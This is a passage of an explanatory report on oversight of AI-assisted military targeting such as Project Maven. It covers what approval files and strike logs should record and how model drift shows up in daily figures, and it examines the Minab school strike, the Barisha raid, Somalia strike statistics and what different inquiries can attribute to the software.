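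The Pentagon also reduced its work on preventing civilian harm. In 2023 it established the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, where 40 civilians, troops and contractors worked at the start of 2025. According to a report described by The Intercept (2026), the centre was on course to become fully operational by the end of 2025, but the Pentagon's cuts prevented this. Before the cuts, the centre had trained 212 people from combatant commands, intelligence agencies and other bodies.

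Toh and Ayoub conclude that the cuts to testing and civilian protection make it harder to ensure that AI-supported systems work as promised and do not cause excessive civilian harm. The armed services and suppliers also run tests, so the cuts do not prove that the Pentagon left any particular system untested. But they often want the system to enter service, so an approving official should ask who ran each test and whether anyone independent checked it. The testing office keeps a list of the programmes it oversees, and legislators can ask whether a given targeting system is on it.

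### What an approval file should contain

An approval file should allow someone who took no part in the decision to judge whether it was justified. It should also give investigators a record of what the force knew before the first attack. For a system that nominates people, vehicles or sites, it should include:

- The permitted uses and places, and the legal category of target. For people, the file should state how the training labels correspond to that category, and how the force will exclude police officers, medics and other protected people.
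- The legal review, including whether the force regards the system as a weapon, a method of warfare or an intelligence tool, with reasons and the dates of the rules applied.
- The model version, data sources, maximum age of each source, threshold, and names of those who may change them.
- Miss rates, false-positive rates and precision at that threshold, separately for each relevant group and setting, with sample sizes, the name of the tester and the conditions left untested.
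- The independent evidence a reviewer must have before approving a nomination, and the steps for checking who else is present.
- The time allowed for each review, the daily cap, and the share of planted errors that reviewers caught.
- Contract terms that give the government access to the model, logs and test data. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon always has the data it needs to monitor proprietary systems.
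- The events that suspend the approval, the person who can withdraw the system from every unit, and an expiry date.
- The signatures of the tester, the legal adviser and the commander, with any objections they raised.

Test results should determine how broad the approval is. Suppose testers measured a precision of 95% for armoured vehicles in open desert and 60% in towns, and had no reliable sample for testing a score that ranks people. The approving official could let the system nominate vehicles in the desert for six months and require confirmation from a second sensor in towns. The force could use the score to decide whom to investigate further, but not as evidence that someone is a fighter. If the supplier delivered a new model after three months, the approval would stop applying until testers had run it on the same test images.

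## Monitoring in use and investigating harm

Test results describe how a system performed before a force began using it. During a war, the terrain, the enemy's behaviour and the underlying intelligence all change, and someone has to notice when the results no longer apply. If a strike kills civilians, investigators have to work out whether the software contributed. Both tasks depend on records the force makes at the time.

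### What to record

In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the Pentagon later sent his family a letter of condolence. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, had said that computer vision from Project Maven helped find the targets. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when reporters asked whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

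A single log entry naming the software that first marked the target would have shown whether AI was involved. Without one, investigators may find no indication of AI only because nobody recorded its use. A fuller log would contain the following.

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Each input, with the date of collection and of the last human check | Whether an old image or label led to the nomination |
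| Version, threshold and score for every model involved | Which model made an error, and whether another setting would have avoided it |
| A copy of what the reviewer saw | Whether a date, a warning or a conflicting report was visible |
| The times at which each person opened and approved the file | How long each check took |
| Comments and refusals, including those in other databases | Whether anyone had already noticed the problem |
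| Video from before and after the strike | Who and what was actually there |

Military systems chain several algorithms together, as Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute explains in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. The second row therefore covers every model, because investigators could not tell where a mistake began if only the final score were logged.

A copy of the reviewer's screen is useful because software can calculate one thing and display another. Accounts still conflict about the output of the USS Vincennes's combat system. Kahn and colleagues wrote that it had correctly identified the Iranian airliner, whereas Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, writes that it marked the airliner with the symbol for a fighter jet. The crew should have trusted the system more if the first account is right, and less if the second is.

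The force should also keep the files on nominations that reviewers rejected, because a log of strikes alone cannot show how often the system was wrong. An office outside the unit should hold a copy, so that the people under investigation do not control the evidence.

### How drift shows

Drift is a change in a model's performance as the conditions of use move away from those in which it was trained and tested. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in desert where the weather abruptly changes the landscape. The model's weights and the look of its bounding boxes don't change, so operators have to look for drift in its performance figures.

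Suppose analysts check 1,000 detections a day and normally reject about 100 as wrong. By chance alone, the number rejected would vary between about 81 and 119 on 19 days out of 20. If they reject 160 on the day after a sandstorm, the model has probably become less accurate, and supervisors can find out within a day. A gradual fall in the model's average confidence score may give an earlier warning, since it can be tracked without human checks, but it is weaker evidence because a model can give high scores to wrong detections.

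Rejected detections do not show which objects the model missed. If the daily number of detections falls from 1,000 to 600 while the drones fly the same routes, the vehicles may have left or the model may have stopped recognising them. Analysts can tell which by searching a random sample of images in which the model marked nothing.

Precision can also fall when the model's error rates stay the same. Suppose a model finds 80% of missile launchers and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles. Among 10,000 vehicles that include 100 launchers, it flags 80 launchers and 99 other vehicles, so its precision is about 45%. If the enemy then hides 75 of the launchers in tunnels, the model flags 20 launchers and still flags 99 other vehicles, so its precision falls to about 17%. The same would happen if an attack destroyed most of the launchers, so success in a campaign is also a reason to check the model's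 precision again.

Monitoring does little good if nobody has to act on the results. In an opinion article on Maven, Hudson suggests borrowing the "error budget" from software engineering, where teams stop releasing new versions once failures exceed an agreed level and resume only when they understand the problem. That would be a sensible minimum, but it leaves the faulty version in use. A rule for targeting would also have to suspend that version or restrict it to places where it still works.

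The data can also go out of date, even if the model works perfectly. If a building's use changes but the database still has the old label, none of the checks above would reveal the error.

### Minab: an outdated record

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that UN and Iranian officials had put the death toll at 168 or more by March. The failure concerned the site's record, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that a face match, an inferred tie or a score for an individual was involved.

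The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Livingstone cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which dates the wall between the school and the compound to between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, commercial images showed painted walls and a football pitch.

The Pentagon has investigated the strike but does not appear to have published its report. The fullest account of its findings is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg article that the Los Angeles Times published in September. Bloomberg's reporters spoke to officials involved in the inquiry, who described a series of missed opportunities, beginning with the record itself.

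In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets. An earlier Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), adds that staff reviewed the building several times in later years without updating that database. It also cites The New York Times' finding that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery.

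The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entries. Congress's audit office found in 2020 that it was "unable to meet current needs", and its replacement is years behind schedule. Old records were a problem long before Maven. In the mid-2010s, some targeting data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the intelligence agencies needed more than a year to update the critical targets there.

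A rough calculation shows how quickly such records decay. If 1% of sites changed their use each year, the share with a wrong label after seven years without a check would be:

1 − 0.99⁷ ≈ 6.8%

Among 1,000 targets with records of that age, about 68 would have the wrong label, compared with about 10 if someone had checked every record within the past year. The 1% figure is hypothetical, and many of the changes would be from one military use to another, but even a few wrong labels could put a school on a list of 1,000 targets.

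Maven had the site under its old label and included it among the targets recommended for the first day. Before the war, staff had spent hours preparing such lists, and Maven did much of that work in several minutes. According to the officials, some Central Command staff expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and it is unclear why they expected this. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault.

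Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for data quality. They added that users often understand a tool differently from what its contract specifies. Both accounts may therefore be correct, because the software could do what the contract required while staff relied on it for something else. An approval file can reduce this risk by listing the checks the software does not make. Supervisors can also plant an out-of-date record in an exercise to see whether anyone notices.

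After the strike, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. One person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was technically possible before the war, but it does not show that Palantir had promised one. There are no public figures on how many outdated records the new tools miss. If staff expect the tools to find everything, they may check even less themselves.

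People also reviewed the target. The process normally includes intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, and The Free Press Journal reports that those involved remained highly confident that the site was a Revolutionary Guards facility. Their agreement added little assurance if they all relied on the same database entry. No civilian-harm specialist examined the site, partly because of staff cuts and partly because planners did not involve these specialists. Such a review was customary but not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether it would have raised doubts.

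Commanders could also order target vetting, an optional step in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement over what a site is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it before the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command vetted targets before the war, so the final report should state whether it vetted this one and, if so, which images the staff used.

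The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not establish that AI chose to bomb a school. A slower process with the same database might have led to the same mistake, although people would have had more time to catch it. Crootof blames the Pentagon's way of choosing targets, not the software, and compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, on a medical facility in 2015 and on misidentified people in 2021. She attributes both to operators who interpreted ambiguous information to fit what they already believed.

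The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this went beyond negligence. According to Hindustan Times, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and at Lamerd, where a second strike the same day killed 22 people. The mission's report isn't binding, and the finding doesn't depend on how much Maven contributed.

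Legislators have struggled to obtain the Pentagon's findings. On 12 March more than 120 Democratic members of the House asked what role AI, including Maven, had played in the strike, and the Pentagon declined to answer publicly while the investigation continued. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that a separate intelligence review was also late. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that a House bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion. Officials had for months called the report nearly complete, while the Pentagon maintained that the investigation was still open. A deadline counted from the date of the strike would be harder to avoid than one counted from the report's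 completion.

### Barisha: a correct detection

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a man named Barakat home after a day's work at an olive press. Drawing on Manson's book about Maven, Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that most American surveillance was trained on the compound, and that Maven detected a vehicle the human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. It killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and Barakat lost his right arm.

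The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

By the measures testers use for detection, Maven succeeded, because it put a box around a real vehicle that people had overlooked. If Barakat's account is right, the fatal mistake was to treat the vehicle as a threat, and no published evidence shows that software made that judgement. Yet without the detection, the commander might never have known the vehicle was there, so software can contribute to a wrongful death without making an error.

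Investigators would need the video, the label on the box the software drew around the car, and a record of what the commander heard about it. If the label was "vehicle" and someone passed it on as "enemy vehicle", the error arose when one person reported to another. Investigators would also need the time between the detection and the attack, to judge whether anyone could have watched the car long enough to see that it was only passing through.

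### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike cannot show whether a system increases or reduces harm overall. Airwars, which has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007, compared the two years before Maven's arrival there with the two years after. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) relays Manson's account that Maven reached Baledogle airbase in December 2017. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a second-hand summary of the article Airwars published with The Intercept. Deaths per strike are calculated from its totals.

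| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes would therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike for about 19.

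The change in the last row could be due to chance. If the shares represent 9 strikes out of 64 and 31 out of 153, the difference is about 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. The number of deaths per strike is even less certain, because one strike on a crowded house can add many deaths.

Other things changed around the same time. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, according to The Intercept (2019). This lifted Obama-era restrictions that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, officers lower in the chain of command could also now approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more extensively.

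The number of strikes was also rising before Maven could have had much effect. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than triple the previous year's number, in a report archived as Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* (2018). Maven was in Somalia for only the last few weeks of that year. Strikes later fell from 219 in Trump's first term to 51 under President Biden, according to The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia*, although Project Maven continued throughout. Policy therefore seems to explain the number of strikes much better than software does. An investigation of 884 air operations in four countries, described in Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, also linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm they may accept.

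Maven may still have led to some of the additional strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets faster. Comparing only the harm per strike would miss that effect, but comparing total deaths would also include the effect of the change in the rules.

Airwars' dated incidents would allow a better comparison of harm per strike before March 2017, from March to December 2017, and afterwards. If harm per strike rose when the rules changed and then stayed level, the rules would be a likelier cause than Maven. The middle period lasts only nine months, so the result might still be unclear. A country where the rules changed in the same way but Maven was not introduced would also be a useful comparison.

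The underlying counts are uncertain too. A UN analysis cited by Horn Diplomat described 74 airstrikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017, of which only 14 were "US supported". Airwars attributes 64 strikes to US forces in a similar period, so the two evidently used different definitions or evidence. There is also little information about some incidents. Airwars, for example, has only a single-source claim for an October 2018 strike that reportedly injured women and children, and grades the harm as contested. If journalists and monitors paid more attention to Somalia after 2017, they may also have found a larger share of the deaths.

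The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. These figures are consistent with its narrower conclusion that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but they are not good evidence that Maven increased harm.

Manson reports that early Maven models had low accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, but this may not apply in Somalia. Their developers first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there, so it was the terrain their training covered best.

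### The case that better detection spares civilians

Supporters of these systems begin by looking at what caused past mistakes. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that found misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. It also found that special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed civilians less often. The 2022 report *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* analysed thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to find problems that AI might solve. In one case, a pilot matched information about a threat to the wrong place and hit civilians and friendly forces.

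Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Palantir software that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. The user chooses the radius and the data, but the search always includes the military's No Strike List of protected sites. Another tool looks for signs of civilians in images, video and documents, and a person confirms or rejects what it finds.

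The first tool probably would not have protected the school at Minab. The magazine notes that the No Strike List can be out of date, and MIDB, the database with the wrong label, is also the national database for no-strike lists, so searching it again would not have been an independent check. Comparison with a public map might have provided one, since the school operated openly. The Pentagon announced an AI project along these lines in June 2026.

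There is evidence so far of how much harm better identification could prevent, but none of how much any software has prevented. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but neither its statement nor the magazine's article gives figures on outcomes.

Any benefit also depends on how many strikes the force carries out. Suppose misidentification causes half of all incidents and software prevents 40% of those. Incidents per strike then fall by 20%, but if the force carries out twice as many strikes, the total rises by 60%:

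2 × 0.8 = 1.6

The total number of incidents would stay below its old level only if strikes increased by less than 25%. In Somalia, strikes increased by 139%, so the rate of incidents per strike would have had to fall by 58% to keep the total constant. Even perfect identification could not have achieved this if misidentification accounted for half of incidents there, as it did in Afghanistan.

Some supporters of the tools accept that speed makes it harder to be careful. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a nonprofit, thinks AI could help armed forces reduce civilian casualties but sees a tension between its speed and checking thoroughly who is nearby. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who welcomes the tools, said they would not suit a war with China, in which there might be thousands of targets a day. By that reasoning, they would have been least useful on the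 first day of the Iran war, which had more than 1,000 targets.

Developers could test their claim on past strikes. They would have to use only the data available before each strike, and keep those strikes out of the training data. Suppose 40 of 200 past strikes harmed civilians, and the software gives a warning for 30 of those 40 and for 32 of the other 160. It then detects 75% of the strikes that harmed civilians, and about half of its warnings are correct. Commanders could use these results to judge whether the warnings were worth the delays.

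### What each kind of inquiry can attribute to the software

Military assessments of civilian harm cover whether a strike hurt civilians, but seldom how the force chose the target. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of them and says that none has examined the technology used to choose the target. US Africa Command accepts responsibility for civilian harm only if the evidence shows that it was more likely than not responsible. It decided that reports of 10 to 12 civilian deaths from strikes near the Somali town of Jamaame in November 2025 did not meet this standard, but did not say whether it had interviewed any witnesses, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*.

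These assessments can differ greatly from outside counts. The Intercept (2020) reported that by early 2020 the command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations in Somalia. Amnesty International had investigated just five strikes and documented 14 deaths, according to The Intercept (2019). The command's two acknowledged casualties were a woman and a child, whom an airstrike killed near El Buur in April 2018. The Pulitzer Center (2023) described a Pentagon investigation that found the personnel had followed standard procedures. The strike came four months after Maven reached Somalia, so investigators could have asked whether the software had marked the vehicle that was hit.

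| Kind of inquiry | What it can establish | What it can attribute to the software |
|---|---|---|
| Military harm assessment | Whether the force probably caused the harm | Nothing, unless it also examines how the force chose the target |
| Field investigation | Who died, and what was at the site | Nothing about the steps before the strike |
| Interviews with officials | What staff knew, expected and relied on | A likely role, which logs would have to confirm |
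| Before-and-after comparison | Whether harm changed across many strikes | An average effect, but only after accounting for other changes |
| Legal fact-finding | Whether the state met its obligations | Usually little, because the state is responsible either way |
| Rerunning the system from its logs | What the software displayed, and why | Whether another version, threshold or input would have changed the output |

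Only the last of these can isolate the software's part in a particular strike. The Pentagon's Minab investigators may have had what they needed to do this, since they examined databases, satellite images, targeting records and computer logs, according to The Free Press Journal. They could correct the site's label, change nothing else and rerun the ranking. If the school dropped off the list, the old label was decisive. If it stayed, something else, such as the naval base next door, was also affecting the ranking.

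At Barisha, investigators could raise the threshold and see whether the box around the car disappeared. This test would not show what people would have done with a different output. To find that out, investigators would have to question those involved, or give similar files to reviewers who did not know the outcome and count how many approved the strike.
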